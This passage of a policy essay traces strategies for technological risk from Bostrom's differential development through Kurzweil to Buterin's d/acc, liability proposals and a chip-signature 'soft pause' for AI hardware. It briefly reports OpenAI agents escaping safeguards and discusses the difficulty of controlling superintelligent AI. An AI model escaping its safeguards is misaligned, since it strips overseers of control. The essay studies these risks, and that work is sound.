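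Other leaders opposed a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). On this view, each company can stop when it finds a problem while the others continue. This works for faults that a company notices in time and can contain, but a company that overlooks a fault may put everyone at risk.

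President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). The best argument for his position is one Kurzweil made in 2000, that whoever abstains hands the technology to a rival. Anthropic had felt this pressure too, and in February it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Buterin draws a different lesson from the race, because he thinks a single dominant AI would itself be one of the main dangers.

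The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the premise that superintelligence is near. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a slowdown now would delay useful products and provide little protection against superintelligent AI. It could still prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which did not require AI close to human level in every field.

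Governments did not require any of these pauses. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary and unenforceable. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China, which might eventually help with the international part of Amodei's plan.

The pauses are compatible with what Kurzweil wrote in 2005. He accepted that society might sometimes need "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" and gave the recombinant DNA moratorium as his example. Biologists ended that moratorium once they had containment to replace it. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself would decide when it had met that condition, and its agents had already escaped safeguards it had trusted enough to start the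 training.

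## From the 2000 debate to differential technological development

Kurzweil accepted temporary moratoriums in 2005, but only as exceptions. Three years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made delay a regular part of the strategy. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveyed dangers that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. He recommended "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies."

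### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He limited this claim to a world with many independent powers and little surveillance, and he had in mind technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. A ban that some people evade might be enough for some dangers, but not for self-replicating nanobots. Because people can still influence how quickly each technology develops, and perhaps which one arrives first, he wanted policy to concentrate on speed and order.

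This reasoning assumes that most dangerous technologies will arrive eventually. Bostrom later called a strong version of that assumption the "technology completion conjecture". His Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg explains in *Differential Technology Development* that, according to the conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. Nielsen disagrees, arguing that the number of possible designs grows so fast that people will never invent most of them. Sandberg accepts this about particular machines but thinks it misses the point, because many different machines could provide the same dangerous capability. Bostrom's proposal can work even if the conjecture is true, while Joy's works as a permanent solution only if it is false for at least a few dangerous capabilities.

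In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He regarded advances that helped attack and defense equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them and gained a lead over its enemies.

In nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defenses in place before offensive capabilities reached "many independent powers". That wording allows a few powers to have the offensive capability first, and they might need it, because in Drexler's plan only assemblers could build the shield. His preferred order therefore requires somebody to hold the dangerous technology and keep it from everyone else while the defense is being built.

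Bostrom illustrated what this could involve with an example in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind. He would temporarily limit the uses of assemblers and monitor them closely, rather than ban them. Countries that refused to cooperate would face pressure, then threats, and as a last resort a preemptive attack. He thought it might be right to compensate the people of the country attacked, since few of them would be to blame.

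Force looks reasonable in the example because everyone can see the disaster coming. Real governments would have to act on forecasts, and forecasts about assemblers have been poor, including the one Kurzweil reported in 2001. A government that trusted that forecast might have started a war over assemblers when nobody was close to building one.

### Where Bostrom and Kurzweil differ

Both men doubted that bans could stop a profitable technology, and both wanted defenses early. Bostrom was much less confident that the defenses would be ready. Like Joy, he thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to build than a shield against it, and he expected a period of vulnerability between the two. He also warned that medicine might not keep up with engineered diseases. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created a mousepox virus that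 killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones.

Kurzweil and Bostrom also wanted to restrain different things. Kurzweil's prohibitions applied only to particular designs, whereas Bostrom was willing to slow down a whole class of tools, including ones with good uses, until the defense was ready.

The most original part of Bostrom's proposal, compared with Kurzweil's, was the idea that people might change the order in which the GNR technologies arrive. Kurzweil mostly treated that order as something to forecast.

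They also differed on enforcement. Kurzweil warned that broad relinquishment would require a totalitarian system, although he accepted some police surveillance. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it would make regulations easier to enforce. He recognized that dictators could misuse it and hoped that citizens would be able to monitor the agencies conducting it. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

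### What Bostrom took from the debate

Bostrom's references and acknowledgments show some of what he drew from the people around the 2000 dispute, most clearly from Drexler. He cites *Engines of Creation* for the active shield, sealed assembler laboratories, and the difficulty of policing a technology that needs no rare isotopes or large plants. Seven of his references link to the Foresight Institute's website. He presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and he thanks Freitas for comments.

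Joy's influence is harder to trace. Bostrom thanks him for discussions and notes that the controversy over the *Wired* essay had drawn attention to some of the same dangers. He does not say what they discussed, and the paper does not address relinquishment by name.

Bostrom cites Kurzweil only for *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as one of several sources on superintelligence and on copying human minds into computers. That book came out in 1999, before Joy's essay, so it cannot contain Kurzweil's reply to Joy. Bostrom also thanks Amara Angelica, who edited Kurzweil's website, for comments. Bostrom could easily have heard of fine-grained relinquishment, but there is no documented evidence that he borrowed from it.

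He knew the Foresight Guidelines, since he cites version 3.7 for its safeguards against gray goo. His remark that a ban could hardly be "100% watertight" closely resembles the drafters' warning about a 99.99 percent effective ban, and he may have taken it from there. But he gives no source, and the idea is simple enough that he could have reached it himself.

A simpler explanation for the overlap between Kurzweil and Bostrom is that Drexler had published the core of the strategy in 1986. He proposed delaying the spread of assemblers while their first owners built a shield. Bostrom's deliberate slowing therefore went beyond Kurzweil's proposal but not Drexler's. Bostrom's contribution was to turn Drexler's plan for one technology into a general principle.

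Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because people have had similar ideas in very different circumstances. In ancient China, the followers of Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors and taught threatened cities to defend themselves. Sandberg suggests this may be the earliest attempt to use one technology to reduce the harm from another. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann anticipated Kurzweil's argument about entanglement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes him as writing that the parts of technology are so intertwined that only "a total elimination of all technological progress" could hold back the harmful ones. He also thought attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years. If so, Bostrom's delays might be short.

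Later writers often leave out the nanotechnology debate. Sandberg's chapter credits differential technological development to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though a 2002 paper introduced the concept. He cites Joy's essay twice but does not cite Kurzweil.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In 2002, Bostrom used his principle to argue for getting superintelligence early. He acknowledged that a badly programmed superintelligence might destroy humanity, but he thought people would have to face that danger eventually. If they survived it, the superintelligence could advise them on policy and help them build nanotechnological defenses faster, which would shorten the period of vulnerability. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it would make it easier to copy human brains into computers, which some people might consider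 a better route to superintelligence.

The argument depends on how the order of development changes each risk. Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if it comes first, and *m* the chance that nanotechnology then does so despite the superintelligence's help. The chance of surviving both is (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*). If nanotechnology comes first, with a risk of *n*, and superintelligence follows with a risk of *b*, the chance is (1 − *n*) × (1 − *b*). If, to use invented numbers, *a* and *b* are both 30 percent, *n* is 20 percent and *m* is 5 percent, the chance of survival is 66.5 percent with superintelligence first and 56 percent with nanotechnology first. Whenever *a* equals *b*, superintelligence should come first as long as it makes nanotechnology any safer.

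The answer changes if people use the extra time to make superintelligence safer. If the delay lowers *b* from 30 to 10 percent, the chance of surviving with nanotechnology first rises to 72 percent, and Bostrom's order becomes the worse one. Many people who accept his principle now believe that alignment research could lower *b* that much, so they apply the principle in the opposite way, by speeding up safety research and slowing down the most capable AI.

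The other reason for the reversal is that AI has advanced quickly since 2002, while nanotechnology's assemblers remain hypothetical. Bostrom's argument for hurrying superintelligence is most urgent if assemblers are about to arrive, because superintelligence might then come too late to protect against gray goo. Superintelligence is now likely to come first anyway, so hurrying it would do little to protect anyone from nanomachines.

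Nielsen doubts that superintelligence would necessarily shorten the period of vulnerability, since it might help attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and he wonders whether opinions simply follow whichever danger people are discussing most. That may be part of the explanation, but people also had good reasons to change their minds, because one technology progressed rapidly and the other did not. Nielsen has come to think it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to build its defenses.

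Bostrom's old concern is still a reason to limit any delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes step risk, which people run once when they make a transition, from state risk, which accumulates as long as they remain in a dangerous situation. It argues that delaying superintelligence by a year might reduce the total risk, but that delaying it by hundreds or thousands of years probably would not. Each further year of alignment research should help less than the one before, while in any year somebody might create another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanomachines. On this reasoning, people should stop waiting once another year would add more risk than it removes.

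Nobody can measure either quantity well. A simple model in *differential technological development some early thinking*, based on survey estimates of various risks, suggested that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's exposure to the most extreme catastrophes. With different estimates for a few very uncertain inputs, the model gave the opposite answer.

Slowing a technology down can also backfire. However, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) reports a widespread view among frontier AI laboratories that society should buy time to develop protective measures. In the paper's model, waiting has an additional benefit if the technology changes from harmful to safe as people work on it, and does so no faster at a larger scale.

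But the period of slow development may be dangerous. A 2 percent monthly risk adds up to about 21.5 percent over a year. Halving the monthly risk but stretching the dangerous period to three years raises the total to about 30 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI development. When safety research was a quarter as productive as the model's main estimate, a fixed ceiling on risk raised the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible, and a delay helps only if people accomplish enough during it.

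### Later versions of the principle

Bostrom returned to the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. On this view, humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons need scarce materials. If anyone could have built one from household supplies, civilization might have ended soon after people learned how to do it.

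Bostrom dismissed a general halt to research as unrealistic and extremely costly, but thought limited restrictions could be worthwhile. As Nielsen notes, one of his examples was avoiding forms of geoengineering that would let a single person drastically alter the climate. This is fine-grained relinquishment, though Bostrom didn't call it that. His 2019 definition of differential technological development also gives special weight to existential risks, including natural ones. But he no longer presented differential development as the center of the strategy. He thought a sufficiently vulnerable world might also need much more effective policing and stronger global governance, and some of the measures he considered were close to the total surveillance Kurzweil had warned against.

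Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapted the principle for governments, research funders and companies in *Differential technology development*. They wanted policymakers to consider how technologies affect one another and to use the order in which they arrive to reduce risk. Their summary, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, distinguishes four kinds of technology. The table's examples are mostly Sandberg's, and the last column adds the closest counterparts from the nanotechnology debate.

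| Kind of technology | What it does | Example | Counterpart in nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | Pathogens altered to spread more easily | Free-living replicators |
| Safety | Changes a risky technology to make it less harmful | Locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons | Broadcast architecture |
| Defensive | Reduces the danger without changing the risky technology | Seat belts and airbags | Active shields |
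| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels | Factories that need no free-living replicators |

The boundaries are not exact. An airbag, for example, could count as a safety technology because installing one changes the car. Policymakers can tolerate that ambiguity, since both kinds reduce risk.

Substitutes are the most useful addition to Kurzweil's scheme. His proposal relied on prohibitions and defenses, but people give up a dangerous technology much more readily when they can get the same benefits another way, as they did with CFCs.

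Solar power shows that people can deliberately speed up the development of a substitute. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module fell by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 percent of the original. He considers this a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings, which took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. But solar power took decades to become cheap, and a defense against an engineered plague might be needed sooner.

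Speeding up is also easier to organize than slowing down, as Yudkowsky had pointed out. If ten funders each independently have a 30 percent chance of recognizing a valuable defensive project, the chance that at least one funds it is about 97 percent. Slowing a dangerous project requires all ten to refuse. Sandberg therefore emphasizes promoting protective technologies more than delaying dangerous ones, which moves the principle back toward Kurzweil's position.

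In the 2023 revision of their preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues also described the approach as only one way to generate policy options, not a substitute for wider governance of innovation. They dropped Bostrom's term from the title of the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

### Telling dangerous technologies from protective ones

All these versions require someone to decide which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. Nielsen thinks the distinction is often unstable. He does not deny that some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials, but the principle is meant to guide decisions about new technologies whose effects may take decades to appear.

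Reagan's missile shield, which was meant to destroy weapons in flight, is one of his examples. Many analysts argued that this seemingly defensive system would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation and therefore more willing to strike first. If they were right, the shield could have made nuclear war more likely, partly because the Soviet Union might have attacked early out of fear.

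Even vaccines, which seem safer to classify as defensive, could aid an attack if a government vaccinated its own people and then released the disease against an enemy. Withholding a vaccine from a particular group would also turn it into a weapon. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. His example shows that the same product can have opposite effects depending on who has access to it.

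The best reply is that people can judge some technologies well enough to act, even if not all. Sandberg thinks this is easiest when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. A protective technology should act directly on the problem, and people should be able to agree on whether it works.

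Nielsen's two examples look different by this standard. A vaccine acts directly on a disease, so its main effect is easy to predict, and a government can largely remove its offensive use by sharing the doses. A missile shield affects the risk of war through the enemy's reaction, which is much harder to predict. Clean indoor air would pass the test easily, and so would quantum-resistant encryption, Sandberg's example of the principle at work. Engineers know that a powerful quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, and they are trying to replace that encryption before anyone builds one.

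This reply keeps the principle but narrows its scope. Sandberg expects the principle to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are varied and unpredictable, and AI is the most important of those. The principle is also less useful when funders make mistakes. If having ten funders makes it likely that at least one will support a good defensive project, it also makes it likely that at least one will support a harmful project that looks defensive.

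Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators regularly reassess whether a line of research still reduces risk. Reassessment can stop further funding, but it may come too late to contain results already published. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

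## Defensive accelerationism compared with the position of 2000

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin proposed a version of differential technological development that he called d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. It calls for speeding up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power. Fortune (2023) presented his 10,000-word essay as a response to venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto," which had praised technology and free markets the month before.

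Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He also thought that people have to choose the direction because the pursuit of profit will not lead to the right one. His label, d/acc, plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technology in general. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. People who agreed on little else praised the essay. 80,000 Hours noted that both Andreessen and an online account devoted to the dangers of AI had recommended it to their followers.

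### Defense in four domains

Buterin splits physical defenses by size, into large-scale protection and biology. He splits digital defenses by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls the task cyber defense when they can, as with a break-in to an account, and information defense when they can't, as with a disputed news story.

For large-scale protection, he is less interested in missile interceptors than in equipment that lets people manage without long supply chains. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from disrupted supplies, not from blast and radiation. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. Starlink is defensive but not decentralized, because a single American company runs it and can decide where it works.

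In *d/acc*, a follow-up essay published in January, Buterin (2025) imagined a pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists sequence the virus, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it. Filters already clean most indoor air. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if infected, and the outbreak dies out within two months. Assuming those people infect nobody and everyone mixes evenly, the outbreak shrinks only if the filters have already brought the reproduction number *R* below 2.5, because the other 40 percent go on spreading the virus. The plan therefore depends mainly on equipment that owners install years in advance.

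His main tool for cyber defense is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government signs the data in a passport's chip with a secret key. The owner's phone can then prove to a website that it holds data with a valid signature, without showing the owner's name or passport number. The site can keep out automated accounts without building a database of its visitors, though it still has to trust the government that issued the passport.

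In information defense, Buterin admires Community Notes, a system on the social network X, formerly Twitter, in which users write corrections to misleading posts. The algorithm favors notes that people from across the political spectrum rate as helpful, so a large group cannot get a note displayed just by voting together. Here too, a single company owns the platform.

### Why easy defense might keep societies free

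Buterin favors defense because it saves lives and because it lets small communities hold out and govern themselves. When attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest party rules everyone. He credits Switzerland's mountains with helping it keep an unusually decentralized democracy, and he also cites the peoples of Zomia, an upland region of Southeast Asia, who long lived outside the control of states. The open Eurasian steppe is his example of a place where attack was easy.

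He also drew on his experience with Gitcoin Grants, a program in which small donors help decide how to divide a shared fund. Some participants disliked seeing money go to Twitter influencers, but when he proposed letting people pay a dollar to reduce a project's share, many of them hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much worse at punishing harm than at rewarding good work. Defensive technology helps such groups because it leaves them less harm to punish. A secure internet reduces the need to chase individual hackers, and quick vaccines reduce the pressure to go after people who spread a disease.

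The geographic argument is weak. The Netherlands became a republic on flat land, while Afghanistan's mountains have sheltered warlords as well as villagers. Buterin himself contrasts Switzerland with the lords and castles of feudal Europe. A castle was easy to defend, but few people could afford one, and its owner could use it to dominate everybody nearby. Easy defense therefore supports freedom only if ordinary people control the defenses. The Gitcoin argument does not depend on geography and describes a real trade-off, since a city with clean indoor air needs fewer lockdowns whoever governs it.

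### The arguments Buterin shares with Kurzweil

Much of Buterin's case against slowing technology resembles Kurzweil's. He begins with the rise in life expectancy, as Kurzweil did before Congress. He worries about slowing even one sector because the sectors are so interconnected, which is the argument from entanglement. He thinks only a powerful world government could stop every small group from experimenting with AI on its own computers. In 2025 he added that giving up progress is unstable in a non-totalitarian world, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

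Neither essay names Kurzweil or Drexler, and Buterin mentions nanotechnology only in passing, as a small-scale threat that will later join biology. He traces his central idea to effective altruists and refers readers to the 2022 paper on differential technology development by Oxford researchers. Their principle came from Bostrom, who had drawn on Drexler and the Foresight Institute. Drexler's ideas thus have a documented route to Buterin through two sets of intermediaries, but Kurzweil's do not. Two people who value technology, fear its misuse and distrust bans could easily arrive at the same arguments independently.

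The table compares Kurzweil's position from 2000 to 2006 with Buterin's from 2023 onward.

| | Kurzweil | Buterin |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Engineered pathogens, then self-replicating nanomachines, then strong AI | Superintelligent AI and permanent dictatorship, with pandemics also important |
| Who builds defenses | Scientists and companies, with large public programs | Open-source developers, companies and communities, with help from donors |
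| Role of the state | Pay for defenses, speed up approvals, regulate, and watch for attackers | Support defenses and set liability rules, with as little central control as possible |
| View of restraint | Narrow prohibitions and occasional temporary moratoriums | Reluctant in general, but willing to pause large-scale AI computing in an emergency |
| Answer to AI | Encourage good values in society and merge with the machines | Build AI as tools for people, then merge, and buy time if necessary |
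| Evidence offered | Computer viruses and long-term technological trends | Recovery from pollution, Swiss and Zomian geography, and experience with Ethereum |

### Who holds the defenses

Kurzweil feared terrorists and careless developers, and mostly trusted governments and responsible laboratories to stop them. He accepted computer-assisted police surveillance and called for better intelligence work. Bostrom's 2002 version of this position allowed for a preemptive attack on a country that refused to cooperate. Buterin thinks the defenders could also be dangerous, so he wants defensive technology to keep working even if the people or AIs in charge turn out not to be good.

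Advances in AI make his worry more serious than it was in 2000. Intelligence agencies could scan telephone calls for key words then, but people had to study the results, which limited how many citizens a government could watch closely. Buterin expects AI to remove that limit. He fears that an elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could control a country. He also fears that robot soldiers would remove another check on dictators, since human soldiers sometimes refuse orders. A surveillance system of the kind Kurzweil accepted would therefore give its owners far more power today.

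The COVID-19 pandemic strengthened his distrust of central authorities. He points out that governments had funded gain-of-function research, which may have caused the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The second example is better evidence, because the virus's origin remains unsettled and an official mistake about how a virus spreads affects public health advice almost everywhere.

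Defenses that work without a trusted center have a limit. An air filter removes a germ no matter who released it, but if a hidden laboratory were building a replicator that no filter or immune response could stop, somebody would have to find the laboratory first. Kurzweil's police surveillance addresses that case, and d/acc mostly does not. The Foresight Institute's multipolar active shield was an attempt to provide surveillance without a trusted center by letting many parties watch one another.

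Kurzweil and Buterin also disagree about markets. Kurzweil thought buyers would push AI toward widely held values, and he praised antivirus software for developing without regulation. Buterin argues that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and that solar panels became cheap because people deliberately improved them over decades. His own experience with Ethereum supports his view. More than 70 percent of the network once ran on a program called Prysm, so a flaw in Prysm could have disrupted all of Ethereum. Developers worked to persuade operators to switch, and the share fell below 45 percent.

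Buterin uses cryptocurrency as a precedent for successful defense, much as Kurzweil used computer viruses. Anyone who breaks into the right digital wallets can anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet he notes that most of the money has gone unstolen for over a decade. This is better evidence than the record of early viruses, because thieves have an enormous incentive to attack and no reason to hold back. But it mostly shows what people can protect when they stand to lose their own money, and the losses are still large. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in a single attack.

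The two men have similar long-term answers to superintelligent AI. Buterin doubts that people could keep giving orders to a much smarter machine. He asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and thinks most adults could soon talk the child into signing a paper that frees them. He wants developers to begin with tools that keep a person involved at each step, such as image editors in which an artist and an AI take turns. Brain-computer interfaces would later shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might run their minds on computers. He would like an open-source movement to lead this work so that no company controls the devices that read people's thoughts.

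Like Kurzweil's plan, Buterin's fails if superintelligent AI arrives before the brain interfaces do. It also conflicts with his expectation that civilizations that let machines decide will outcompete those that insist on human control. The same competition would favor machines that operate without a slow human partner.

### Liability for AI disasters

In his second essay, Buterin tried to answer the criticism of d/acc he found most convincing, which came from people worried about AI safety. They agreed that fifty years would be enough to build good defenses, but feared that AI as capable as people was three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. Speeding up defenses would not be enough on that schedule, so somebody would have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

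Buterin was wary of ordinary regulation. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the end of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model for a reported $6 million, so Buterin thought the cost limit was out of date. Laws also tend to exempt the military, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

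He therefore started with liability, which lets victims sue after an AI causes harm. Courts could hold the user, the company that offers the AI as a service, or the AI's developer responsible. He liked making users liable because they would then prefer tools that do only what they ask. But many users could never pay for a disaster, so he also favored making companies liable in proportion to how much control they keep over their AI.

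His more unusual suggestion was to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a company's computers and used them to cause a catastrophe, the company would owe damages for leaving them unprotected. This would give nearly every organization a reason to improve its security, which would address the underspending on protection that the White House economists had described. It could also ruin a small hospital that had been a victim itself, so a court would have to consider what precautions the hospital could afford. Liability also has the same limit as insurance, since nobody can collect damages after human extinction.

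### The soft pause

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, which he called a soft pause. It would stop only industrial AI hardware, the kind used in data centers, so ordinary laptops would keep working.

Under the version he found most promising, manufacturers would put a secure chip in every new piece of industrial AI hardware. Once a week, three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, would each publish a digital signature. The chip would let the hardware run for another week only if all three signatures were valid. The same signatures would work for every device in the world, so the bodies could not stop one country's machines without stopping all the others.

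The scheme resembles Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which a nanomachine stops when its instructions stop arriving. The AI hardware would receive permission instead of instructions, but an attacker could defeat either scheme in much the same way, by removing the lock or building hardware without one. A military with its own chip factory might build chips without the lock, though ASML's near-monopoly on lithography machines would make a leading-edge factory hard to equip in secret.

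A pause would be possible only some years after manufacturers began adding the locks, because older hardware would lack them. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and no machines wore out, locked hardware would make up 90 percent of it after about 3.3 years and 99 percent after about 6.6. On the six-year schedule Buterin's critics use, governments would have to start almost immediately.

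The effect would also wear off. He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. If better algorithms tripled what a given amount of computing could accomplish each year, they would make up for a tenfold cut in about two years and a hundredfold cut in about four. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers need computing power to test new ones.

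Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development supports a smaller gain, perhaps tenfold, and part of that gain came from research done before the pandemic.

Any one of the three bodies could also stop the machines by withholding its signature. If each had a 5 percent chance per year of failing to sign because of error, sabotage or a political dispute, the chance of an unintended shutdown would be about 14 percent a year. As more of the economy came to depend on AI, each body could use the threat of a shutdown more effectively. Buterin's scheme would reduce abuse of this power by making a shutdown apply equally to everyone, but it would still create the kind of center that d/acc was supposed to avoid.

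### Whether this is relinquishment again

A soft pause would be a temporary but unusually broad relinquishment. It would stop medical research in large data centers along with the dangerous work, and Kurzweil had objected to broad relinquishment on the grounds that it cancels cures. He accepted "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums". A pause of one or two years would be temporary, but a cut of up to 99 percent in computing power is hard to call targeted. Joy wanted lasting limits on knowledge, whereas Buterin would use the pause to build defenses and then let work resume.

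Buterin's first essay also raised a proposal closer to Joy's, though only as a question. In polls on three platforms, he had asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or controlled by a single group with a ten-year lead. Majorities chose delay in all nine versions, and by at least two to one in seven. He asked whether agreements to ban extremely advanced AI research outright, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, might therefore be more popular than licensing a few developers. The respondents were mostly his own online followers and people like them, so the polls suggest that his audience dislikes monopoly more than delay, but they are poor evidence of what the public wants.

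By 2026 he supported restraint before any emergency. In a public debate that March, reported by Coinlive, he said that human-level AI would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but he doubted that humanity could choose the slower path.

On November 8 he defended opponents of new data centers. Five days earlier, voters in ten American states had voted on 41 local data center measures, 28 of which proposed banning construction or placing a moratorium on it. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) summarizes his reasons. Thanks to better algorithms, existing data centers will be able to do in four years what larger ones could have done in two, so the delay is short. The world needs that time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. Each year of slower AI would set science back by much less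 than a year, because science also depends on many other things.

These reasons address Kurzweil's complaint about lost cures better than his complaint about displacement. After a local ban, a data center can move to another state or country, where it runs just as well. The three-signature scheme would avoid this by covering hardware everywhere, but no government has adopted it. Buterin's first reason also implies a limit on what a slowdown can achieve. If algorithms make up for the missing data centers in two years, defenders gain at most two years.

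### Threats that allow only one attempt

Buterin observes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes. His examples are smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. These problems built up over years while people could measure the harm and change course. A hostile superintelligence or a fast-spreading engineered plague might leave nobody to build the technology that would fix it.

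Buterin accepts the premise and treats AI as fundamentally different from earlier technologies. His best reply is that defenses such as clean air and secure software do not depend on learning from the first attack. This works against threats similar enough to known ones for a general barrier to stop them, but d/acc offers only extra time against a threat that gets around all the barriers at once. His response to *AI 2027* also relied on a trustworthy AI.

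AI may also make attack easier in one of his own domains. A developer can train a system to persuade people and measure success by how many change their minds. Training a system to protect people's judgment is harder, because somebody has to decide when a person was right to change their mind. A tool like Community Notes avoids part of this difficulty by relying on agreement between people who usually disagree. But both sides can share a false belief, and a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince them of one.

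### Paying for defenses that everyone shares

A person who installs an air filter protects visitors who pay nothing for it, so a market will supply too few. The problem is worse for d/acc than for Kurzweil's program, which could rely on governments to buy what the market would not. Buterin also wants developers to publish their designs, which lets competitors copy them. He accepts that this makes many traditional businesses unworkable and considers good public funding essential.

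Buterin has helped develop several ways to distribute such money without a central committee. Under quadratic funding, which Gitcoin uses, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project that receives $1 from each of 100 people is due $10,000, while one that receives $100 from a single person is due only $100. A shared pool pays the difference between the donations and the total, usually scaled down because the pool is limited. The formula favors projects with wide support, but Buterin admits that it turns funding into a popularity contest and neglects useful software that the public never sees.

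Buterin's later method, deep funding, tries to correct this. Jurors estimate which of two projects contributed more to a third, but only for a small random sample of such comparisons. AI models compete to fill in the rest, and the models whose answers best match the jurors' get the most weight. Buterin prefers these small comparisons because people judge large values badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

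Both methods distribute money but don't raise it. The American government could spend more than $12 billion on Project BioShield because it can collect taxes. A decentralized program has to find donors, who may lose interest long before the next pandemic.

### Defensive tools that help attackers

Buterin concedes that some technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, but he does not think this makes the distinction useless, just as disputes over what counts as freedom do not make freedom a useless idea. His guidance is to favor tools with little offensive use. An independent food supply is hard to turn against anyone, whereas a country could use a missile shield to prepare for a first strike.

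Openness makes the problem harder. Buterin wants vaccine designs that people anywhere can check and make locally. Local production could save many lives by shortening the wait for doses. But if it required machines that make DNA or RNA from any sequence, it would weaken the screening of orders, which works best when a few companies fill most of them. One compromise would be to publish the vaccine's design but restrict the machines to approved sequences. Buterin's supporters might dislike this, since somebody would have to decide which sequences to approve.

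### Verdon's case for going faster

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the chip company Extropic, objects to d/acc from the other direction. He became the best-known advocate of e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He and Buterin debated on a podcast produced by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. The description of the episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), summarizes e/acc as the view that people should go faster because "progress is the only path forward", and d/acc as the view that they should accelerate carefully or risk losing control. The two disagreed about whether anyone can steer acceleration at all.

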